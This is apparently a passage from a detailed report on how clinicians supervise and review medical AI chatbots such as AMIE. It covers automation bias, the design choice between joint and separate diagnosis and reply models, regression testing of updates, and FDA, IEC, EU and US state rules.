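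The absence of stops therefore does not show that AMIE would have managed equally well alone. In at least two chats, a physician added safety information that AMIE had not covered well enough. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3 percent, even for similar patients. These patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Nobody needed AMIE to send them to an emergency department, so the study did not test the situation in which a wrong reply is most dangerous.

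Live supervision uses more clinician time than the other arrangements. A physician supervised each chat from start to finish, which was followed by a conversation with the patient and then an ordinary appointment with another clinician. That is reasonable for a first study, but a clinic that did this routinely would use more physician time per patient than it does without the model.

### Reading the transcript afterwards

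In the Boston study, the clinic also sent the treating clinician the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses to review after the conversation and before the appointment. A clinician who reads them can still prevent a wrong treatment. But the patient had already seen the list, sometimes days earlier, so this review came too late to prevent false reassurance before the appointment.

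Clinician review also works only if someone reads the transcript. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read it. In the other 44, they found the material helpful in 33 cases and thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25.

AMIE's first diagnosis matched the final one for 55 of the 98 patients (56 percent). The final diagnosis was among its top three for 73 patients (75 percent) and its top seven for 88 (90 percent). A reader who looks only at the first diagnosis would therefore start with a wrong one in more than four of ten cases.

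The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. Three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the record eight weeks later, but the clinicians who wrote those records had received AMIE's list before the appointment. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on clinicians' judgement, which the list could have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients. That difference could be due to chance or simpler illnesses, but the study can't rule out that some clinicians adopted AMIE's suggestions.

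The study had no comparison group of similar patients who saw a clinician without the chat first, so it can't show whether AMIE led to better diagnoses, worse ones or the same ones. Physicians rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of diagnoses as similar in quality, without knowing the source of each list. However, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and most also had AMIE's transcript. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

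Staff can also review replies after they are sent. In the trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, staff monitored all its responses and contacted participants when they saw a problem. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response, such as medical advice. In all 28 cases, the message had already been sent, so this kind of monitoring can limit the harm from a bad reply but can't keep the participant from reading it.

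### Reviewing only flagged conversations

Clinicians at a large service can't read everything, so the service may use software to select what they read. The software can flag a case for certain words, a high-risk diagnosis, low confidence or a request from the patient. The service then has to decide whether the model keeps replying while the case waits, who responds and how quickly.

ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, uses a form of clinician review. Vedadi and colleagues report that it sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a response. The bot then adds the resulting information to its knowledge base. This process depends on the bot withholding a reply when it has no answer, so a confident wrong answer would not trigger the same escalation.

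Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a day, 100 of which contain a dangerous reply. The flag marks 80 of those 100 and 10 percent of the harmless conversations, so clinicians have 80 + 990 = 1,070 conversations to read. If they recognise 60 percent of the dangerous replies they see, they catch 48. They would catch 60 if they read all 10,000 conversations with the same care. With the flag, clinicians therefore catch four fifths as many dangerous replies for about a ninth of the reading, although more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

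The result depends heavily on the 80 percent, and flags can fail in surprising ways. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, messages directing people to crisis support appeared more often when a suicidal patient described no specific method than when the patient described one. Flagged conversations also can't show which cases the flags missed, so clinicians have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations as well.

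### How many errors reviewers catch

All four arrangements rely on a clinician recognising a bad reply. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. Of the 156 drafts they assessed, the doctors judged 58 percent acceptable without changes. They thought 7.1 percent could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and one could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it.

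The doctors in that study were looking for harm because the researchers had asked them to rate it. Even so, their edited replies were closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies they had written unaided. A draft can therefore influence what a doctor tells the patient even when the doctor edits it.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors doctors miss when they review AI drafts. Twenty primary care physicians answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. This was a small simulation, and doctors may be more careful with their own patients. But they also have less time at the end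 of a working day, and real errors may be rarer and so harder to stay alert for.

Style offers little help in spotting errors, because a wrong draft can be as pleasant to read as a right one. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies as more empathetic and readable than doctors' replies, with no significant difference in accuracy.

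Clinicians are nevertheless expected to catch these errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) discusses a crisis of confidence in such checks alongside a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards, which holds physicians accountable for any harm from their use of AI.

### What happens to 1,000 drafts

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are dangerous. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the dangerous drafts, they stop 30 and send 20, so one patient in 50 still receives a dangerous reply. If they caught only a third, as reviewers did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, they would send about 33.

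The 20 dangerous drafts that got past the first reviewer are probably harder to spot than the original 50, so a second reviewer would catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 25 of the 50 contain an obvious error, which a reviewer catches 95 percent of the time, and 25 a subtle one, which a reviewer catches 25 percent of the time. The first reviewer still catches 30 in total, but nearly all of the remaining 20 contain subtle errors. Adding the second reviewer doubles the clinic's reviewing time and catches only about 6 more, so 14 go out. If the second reviewer also caught 60 percent, only 8 would go out.

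Clinicians also have limited time for review. At 30 seconds per draft, 1,000 drafts take more than eight hours, and at two minutes they take 33 hours. Reviewers under pressure to finish may read faster and miss more errors, so a test without time pressure probably overstates the share of errors they catch in practice.

### When the software suggests the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The best evidence for it comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong suggestions.

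Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73 percent of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, which should have exposed the bias. Their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement over seeing the biased predictions alone was too small to rule out chance.

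Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The correct and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

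*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a trial with a language model. The trial randomly gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, either sound advice on six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Those who received some faulty advice scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others.

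These experiments all asked clinicians to make a diagnosis, not to judge whether a reply to a patient was safe. But a reviewer who accepts a wrong diagnosis is likely to accept a reply based on it, so the results are relevant to any system that shows reviewers both.

### A label beside the draft

A joint model can show the reviewing clinician its diagnosis next to the drafted reply. A correct diagnosis can help the clinician spot an unsafe reply that contradicts it, but the clinician may stop checking if the reply agrees with a wrong diagnosis.

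In a hypothetical example, 50 drafts are dangerous, and reviewers who see no label catch 60 percent of them. Reviewers who see the label catch 90 percent of the dangerous drafts when the label is right, but only 40 percent when it is wrong.

| Dangerous drafts with a right label | Dangerous drafts with a wrong label | Caught without the label | Caught with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
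| 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | 25 |

The label becomes less useful to the reviewer the more often it and the reply are both wrong. A joint model produces both from the same vectors, so shared errors are likely, and a design that works well with separate networks may work less well with a joint model.

The Boston supervisors also warned that AMIE's output could anchor clinicians, giving an early suggestion too much influence over their later judgement. The study did not measure how often this happened. A clinic could do so by giving reviewers the same drafts with a right label, a wrong label or none, and comparing how many dangerous drafts they catch. It could also try to limit anchoring by having reviewers read the patient's messages and record how urgent the problem seems before they see the label and the draft. Reviewers could still use the label afterwards to spot contradictions,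 but this process takes longer, and under time pressure they may enter the first rating without much thought.

### Would showing uncertainty or adding a separate flag help?

One response to these problems is to show the reviewer how uncertain the model is. Shleifer and colleagues' study of suggested replies provides some evidence for this, since bad suggestions were much rarer in the half of conversations where the model was most confident. A reviewer could spend less time on that half and more on the rest.

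The Boston study is less encouraging, because AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation whether its final list was right or wrong, and higher confidence was not associated with better accuracy. To measure confidence, Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model AMIE itself ran on for the first 50 chats, to extract the probabilities AMIE had assigned to each diagnosis. AMIE had written these probabilities in its notes, so a well-calibrated classification head might do better.

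Even if a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 90 percent probability of bronchitis, about ten of them have something else, and the reviewer can't tell from the probability which ten. Displayed uncertainty is most useful when the conversation is ambiguous, for example when two diagnoses are almost equally likely. It is least useful when the model has overlooked a symptom or never asked about it, because that symptom then doesn't affect the probability. A high probability could even make the reviewer less careful with those patients.

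A flag from the same network has a similar weakness. In the service with 10,000 conversations, the flag picked out 80 of the 100 dangerous replies. If developers measured that 80 percent on emergencies in general, but the model writes most of its dangerous replies when it has failed to recognise the emergency, the flag might pick out only 40. Reviewers would then catch 24, and 76 would reach patients instead of 52. Developers therefore need to test the flag on the model's own dangerous replies, because it may catch a far smaller share of them than of emergencies overall.

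An independent flag avoids part of this problem. A separate network that reads only the patient's messages, or a simple rule that flags certain combinations of symptoms, can detect "it hurts when I breathe in" even if the joint model gave it little weight. Using a separate agent is not enough to make the check independent. Guardrailed AMIE's checking agent and dialogue agent both run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they may miss the same things. The checking agent also looks for individual advice and does not check whether the diagnosis is right.

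Even a truly separate flag is based only on what the patient has written. If neither the patient nor the model mentions the swollen leg, that evidence is missing from the transcript, whether a network, a rule or a physician checks it. A separate flag also adds false alarms, and reviewers may come to treat an unflagged draft as already checked.

A clinic can test its review process by occasionally adding a known dangerous draft to the reviewers' queue and having the software block it if someone approves it. These drafts should include some whose label is wrong but agrees with the reply, and some that the flag has missed. If reviewers approve 8 of 20, they have caught 60 percent, but with so few drafts their true catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 36 to 81 percent.

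## Whether separate components are easier to test, update and approve

A separate flag is a small step towards a design with separate components for the diagnosis and the reply. In that design, developers can test each component against its own standard and replace one without retraining the other. However, information can get lost in the handover between them.

### An expert system picks the question

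*MEDCOD* (Compton, Valmianski and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for taking a patient's history that separates what to ask from how to ask it. Medical experts maintain its knowledge base of 830 diseases and 2,052 findings, such as symptoms and signs. An expert system uses this knowledge base and the patient's age, sex and answers so far to work out the likely diseases and pick the next finding to ask about. A small classifier chooses the tone, and DialoGPT, an early dialogue model, words the question.

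The network's task is narrow enough to test directly, because its question only has to ask about the chosen finding. If that finding is abdominal pain, "Do you have severe abdominal pain?" fails the test, because a patient with mild pain would truthfully say no and the expert system would wrongly record no pain.

Five medical professionals rated questions on a five-point scale, giving MEDCOD 4.87 for medical accuracy and 3.89 for empathy. A version trained only on the experts' own wording scored 4.96 and 2.77. In 90 ratings of side-by-side conversations, the professionals preferred MEDCOD 49 times and the other version 16 times, and rated the two equally 25 times. The freer wording therefore reduced accuracy only slightly and made the conversation more pleasant. However, the professionals chose a diagnosis in advance and answered the questions to support it, so the test does not measure how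 often the system would diagnose real patients correctly. MEDCOD also only asks questions, which is less risky than giving advice.

### A language model extracts the findings

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes ClaMPAPP, a system for children with suspected appendicitis. Llama 3.1 8B fills in a form from a clinical note instead of asking questions. The form has 36 entries, such as temperature, nausea and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. Fixed rules blank out impossible values, such as a temperature above 42 °C. XGBoost, a conventional classifier that combines many small decision trees, then computes the probability of appendicitis from the form, and the language model summarises the result for a clinician. Because patients receive no reply, ClaMPAPP is similar to the systems discussed so far but not a direct alternative to them.

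The researchers trained XGBoost on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg. They tested the whole system on 202 other children from Regensburg and 301 from Düsseldorf, and compared it with language models that diagnosed directly from the notes.

| System | Regensburg: missed, of 86 | Regensburg: false alarms, of 116 | Düsseldorf: missed, of 230 | Düsseldorf: false alarms, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
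| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |

In Regensburg, a Llama model missed 21 cases when it made the diagnosis itself. When the same model only filled in the form and XGBoost made the diagnosis, the system missed 2. But only XGBoost had been trained on data from 580 local children, so some of the improvement may come from training rather than from separating the tasks. A Llama model fine-tuned on the same data would have been a fairer comparison.

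ClaMPAPP's advantage over flagging every child is much less clear in Düsseldorf than in Regensburg. In Düsseldorf, it avoids 28 false alarms but misses 15 cases, so flagging everyone would be better if missing a case is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. In Regensburg, it avoids 88 false alarms and misses 2 cases.

Some details also cast doubt on the figures. ClaMPAPP's results in Düsseldorf are identical to those of LightGBM, a different classifier tested on the hospital's original tables, and the paper does not explain why. The form also includes the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives and which an operation can prolong. If XGBoost used that entry, the results are probably too good. Finally, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the synthetic notes from the hospital tables, so they were probably easier for the same model to read than real notes would be.

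### How errors pass down a pipeline

An error in one component's output becomes part of the next component's input. When XGBoost worked from the Regensburg tables, it missed 1 case and raised 20 false alarms among 200 children. When it worked from the forms that Llama had filled in, it missed 2 and raised 28 among 202. The two groups differ slightly in size, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much accuracy was lost by going through text. Testing XGBoost alone would not have revealed this loss.

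A small error rate per finding can also leave many notes with at least one error. Bateni and Abdolali checked 31 of the synthetic Regensburg notes against the tables and found 21 errors in about 620 findings, or 3.4 percent, but only 14 of the notes were completely correct. If each of 20 findings has an independent 3.4 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.966²⁰, or about 50 percent. These errors arose in writing the notes, but the same calculation applies to extracting findings from them.

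The fixed rules flag a temperature of 83 °C, but they miss an entry of 37.8 °C when the temperature in the note is 38.7 °C. A form can also lose information even when every entry is correct. If it has an entry for chest pain but none for pain on breathing in, the classifier does not receive what the woman with the cough said about her side. A joint model takes her own words as input, so it can use that detail. But a doctor can see that the form's entry for swollen legs is blank, and could not find such a gap by reading an encoder's vectors.

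Bateni and Abdolali also swapped the two halves of each note's template and had Llama rewrite it. In Regensburg, ClaMPAPP's false alarms rose from 28 to 39 and its missed cases fell from 2 to 0. The accuracy of Llama alone dropped from 66 to 48 percent. The researchers conclude that the pipeline is more robust. In Düsseldorf, however, the swap lowered ClaMPAPP's accuracy from 81 to 76 percent and raised GPT-5.5's from 71 to 80 percent.

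### Learning questions and diagnoses together

The argument for joint training is that the best next question depends on which diseases are likely, and the diagnosis depends on the answers. Researchers have tested this with several systems that use standard symptom lists instead of free text. Each system picks a symptom to ask about, and a simulated patient answers from a recorded consultation.

*MTDiag* (Hou, Cen and colleagues, 2023; unrelated to the 2026 dataset of the same name) trained one encoder with two heads. One head predicts which other symptoms the patient has, and the other learns to group patients by disease. Removing the disease task lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1.0, 1.7 and 1.4 points on three sets of real consultations, but raised it by 0.2 points on the largest dataset, which has 30,000 synthetic patients. Learning about diseases therefore seems to help the choice of questions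 most when data are scarce. For the final diagnosis, however, a new head trained from scratch without the shared encoder gave better results.

*CoAD* (Wang, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) uses one decoder with a symptom head and a disease head. Earlier systems learned to diagnose from complete lists of symptoms but had to work with partial ones in use. CoAD learns to predict the disease after each answer as well as at the end. On average, it improved diagnosis by 2.3 percent over the best earlier systems. Part of the gain comes from the extra disease labels after each answer, and developers could train a separate classifier on the same labels. The experiments don't compare shared parameters with separate ones, so they don't show how much sharing contributes.

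Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *DxFormer*, describe their system as decoupled, with a decoder that picks the questions and an encoder that makes the diagnosis. But the separation is only partial, because the two components share the vectors that represent each symptom and training minimises the sum of their losses. The components are still easy to swap. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, accuracy fell by only 2.5 to 3 points.

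All three papers report results on Dxy, a small dataset from a Chinese health website, with a limit of ten questions.

| System | What the two tasks share | Correct diagnoses | Average questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DxFormer | Symptom vectors | 81.7% | 6.3 |
| MTDiag | An encoder, during training | 81.9% | 9.6 |
| CoAD | A decoder | 85% | 9.3 |

CoAD's test set has 104 patients, so a three-point lead is about three people. These results don't show a clear advantage for either approach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CoAD would also need separate components to read patients' messages and word its questions, so in a chat service it would be the middle step of a pipeline.

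Chen and colleagues also measured how much a diagnosis depends on the questions asked. On a dataset with ten diseases, a classifier was right 50 percent of the time when given only what patients had volunteered, and 71 percent of the time when given every recorded symptom. A diagnosis component that passes its own tests can therefore still do badly when another component asks the wrong questions.

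### One model against two

Pi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Image Interpretation to Clinical Reasoning*, compared one model with two on the same patients. The task was to use a chest X-ray and a summary of the doctor's notes to predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events within a year, and to write an explanation. In the single-model version, one network did both. In the two-model version, the same network wrote the explanation, and BioGPT, a smaller medical language model, predicted the risk from that text and the first network's internal vectors. The table gives the AUROC for one model and then for two.

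| Base model | Patients from the training hospitals | Patients from a public hospital dataset | Emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.632 → 0.730 | 0.705 → 0.774 | 0.768 → 0.842 |
| Lingshu 7B | 0.652 → 0.718 | 0.764 → 0.762 | 0.855 → 0.804 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.625 → 0.711 | 0.700 → 0.756 | 0.779 → 0.849 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.684 → 0.702 | 0.691 → 0.759 | 0.826 → 0.791 |

The two-model versions did better than the single-model versions in nine of the twelve comparisons. Pi and colleagues attribute this to less interference between the tasks. But the single model predicted risk by generating text, while BioGPT had a classification head, so the versions differ in more than the number of models. BioGPT alone, reading only the notes, scored 0.740 on patients from the training hospitals, higher than any two-model version in the table. The gain on those patients may therefore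 come from adding a good text classifier rather than from separating the tasks. The separation is also incomplete, because BioGPT both predicts the risk and writes a short phrase about the likely outcome.

### A head on a frozen model

Developers can also freeze a finished language model and train only a classification head on top of it. Because the model's parameters don't change, it writes the same text with or without the head, and earlier tests of its replies remain valid.

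In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) added such a head to Persian medical language models with 8 billion parameters. It uses the model's attention weights and token probabilities to flag claims that are probably false, and does not diagnose patients. On 1,951 claims from 50 answers, it caught 58 percent of the unsupported claims, and 45 percent of the claims it flagged were unsupported. Another language model had labeled which claims were supported, so these figures partly measure agreement with that model.

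A diagnosis head could work the same way, but it could use only information that the frozen model already computes. Basu and colleagues' classifier on Qwen's internal vectors suggests that this information may be enough to recognise many dangerous cases. As in any joint model, the head and the reply could still miss the same symptom.

Developers can retrain the head without changing the replies, but retraining the language model changes the head's inputs. Ghassabi and colleagues trained a second head for another version of their model, using the same questions and settings. The AUROC was almost identical (0.781 against 0.785). At the default threshold, however, the second head caught 81 percent of unsupported claims instead of 58 percent, and only 30 percent of its flags were right. After such an update, a clinic would have to choose the threshold again.

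### What an update can change

Suppose patients find a joint model's messages cold, and its developers retrain it on warmer ones. Retraining changes the shared parameters, so the model's estimated probability of a clot for the woman with the cough may fall from 8 to 4 percent, even though nobody intended to change the diagnosis. The developers therefore have to retest the diagnoses, the replies, how well the two agree, and whole conversations.

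| Reason for retraining | Joint model | Frozen model with a head | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better replies | Test everything | Test everything, and probably retrain the head | Test replies, agreement and whole conversations |
| Better diagnoses | Test everything | Test diagnoses and agreement, plus replies and whole conversations if they depend on the label | Same as for the frozen model |

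With separate networks, retraining the reply network does not change the diagnosis for any recorded conversation. It can still change diagnoses in live use, because the retrained network may ask different questions and get different answers. Retraining the diagnosis network can also change the conversation. DxFormer stops asking questions once its diagnosis component is 99 percent confident, so a more confident component would shorten the interviews.

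In some joint models, developers can update the replies without changing the diagnosis for a given conversation. If the classification head sits on the encoder, they can freeze both and retrain only the decoder. In a decoder-only model, they can put the changes for replies in an adapter and switch it off for diagnosis, but the software then has to run the network twice.

An update can raise a model's average score while making its answers less consistent, so a better score does not show that the update is safe. Ghassabi and colleagues trained a general model on 57 million tokens of Persian medical text, which raised its accuracy on 168 exam questions from 34.5 to 38.7 percent. In five runs, the original model gave the same answer every time on 44 questions, and the updated model did so on only 10.

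### Comparing the old and new models patient by patient

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. For diagnoses, testers run the old and new models on the same conversations and compare the results for each patient. In an invented example, both models are right for 900 of 1,000 patients.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
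| Old model wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If an update corrects 40 wrong diagnoses but introduces 40 new ones, accuracy does not change, but 40 patients who used to get the right diagnosis now get a wrong one. If the corrected errors were confusions between colds and flu and the new ones are missed heart attacks, the update has made the model much more dangerous.

In the appendicitis study, LightGBM and XGBoost both had an F1 score of 0.881 on the Düsseldorf tables but made different decisions. LightGBM correctly flagged 215 children with appendicitis and raised 43 false alarms, while XGBoost correctly flagged 211 and raised 38. At least nine children would therefore get a different result if a hospital replaced one classifier with the other.

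Some changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Testers can measure this by running the old model twice. If 15 of its correct diagnoses become wrong on the second run, testers would expect about 15 of the 40 new errors even without the update. They should still review all 40, because the comparison doesn't show which errors the update caused.

A statistical test can show whether an overall improvement is likely to be real. If 50 patients change from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, McNemar's test computes

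(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5

If the models were equally accurate, a value this large would occur only about once in 40 tests. The new model is therefore probably better overall, but 30 patients still get a worse diagnosis. Before the test, developers should decide which new errors they will accept. For example, they might reject any update that misses an emergency the old model detected.

For the replies, clinicians can compare the old and new messages for the same conversation without knowing which is which, and count the cases where a safe reply has become unsafe. Testers also need to count patients for whom the label and the reply used to agree but no longer do. They should have the old and new models interview the same simulated patients, to check whether the new model's questions draw out less information. If developers try many updates on the same test patients and keep the best one,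 its score will be too high, so they need new patients for the final check.

### FDA rules for products with two functions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Its *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) is non-binding guidance on products that combine a function the agency reviews with one it doesn't. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the guidance focuses on how the unregulated functions affect the regulated ones. Lenz's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2018) quotes the draft guidance's definition of a function as "a distinct purpose of the product". RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that the agency believes separating device functions where possible can improve risk control and may ask for design validation documents.

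The guidance does not specifically discuss joint models, so how it applies to them is an inference. Diagnosing a patient and talking to one would probably count as two functions even if one network does both. If the replies only collect information, a developer might argue that they are not a device function. The developer would then have to show that the replies don't harm the diagnosis, which is difficult when both use the same parameters. If the replies give medical advice, the FDA would probably want to review them too.

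Under the FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans, from December 2024, a manufacturer can describe future changes to an AI device in advance and, once the agency has authorised the plan, make them without a new submission. The plan has to describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their effects, including how one change affects another. This suggests that a plan to improve a joint model's replies would also have to include tests of its diagnoses. Separate components would make it easier to limit the effects of each change. Regulators revise their rules often, so there may be later versions than those cited here.

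In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had authorised at that time. The committee only gives advice, so the meeting created no new requirements. A developer whose model both diagnoses depression and talks to the patient should probably still expect to provide evidence for each function.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software. US law exempts some of this software from medical device rules, but only if it supports health professionals who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Diagnoses or medical advice sent directly to patients would therefore fall outside the exemption, whether one network or two produced them.

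### Software standards, EU law and state therapy laws

IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical device software, as amended in 2015, requires manufacturers to classify software by the harm it could cause, from class A (no injury) to class C (death or serious injury). Each part of a system takes the class of the whole unless the manufacturer shows that the parts are segregated well enough to classify separately, for example because they run on different processors. By inference, two heads on one network would almost certainly count as one part, so the reply function would have to meet the same requirements as the diagnosis. Two networks could have different classes, but only if a failure in one can't cause harm through the other, which is hard to show if the reply network receives the diagnosis.

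The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The original text applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, so the date in the current text may be later.

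The Act does not require separate networks, but it probably matters whether an override changes the reply the patient receives. With a classification head on the encoder, correcting the label does not change the reply, so the developer would have to hold back the message or generate a new one from the corrected label. In a separated design, the software also has to pass the correction to the component that writes the reply.

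Some US states restrict AI in therapy. An Illinois law from August 2025 forbids licensed professionals to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft treatment plans only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. A 2025 Nevada law bans offering AI that provides what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human.

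These laws apply to what a system does, regardless of how many networks it contains. By inference, a joint model that assesses a client's depression and provides therapy in its replies could break the Illinois law with both outputs, and splitting the work between two networks would not make it legal.
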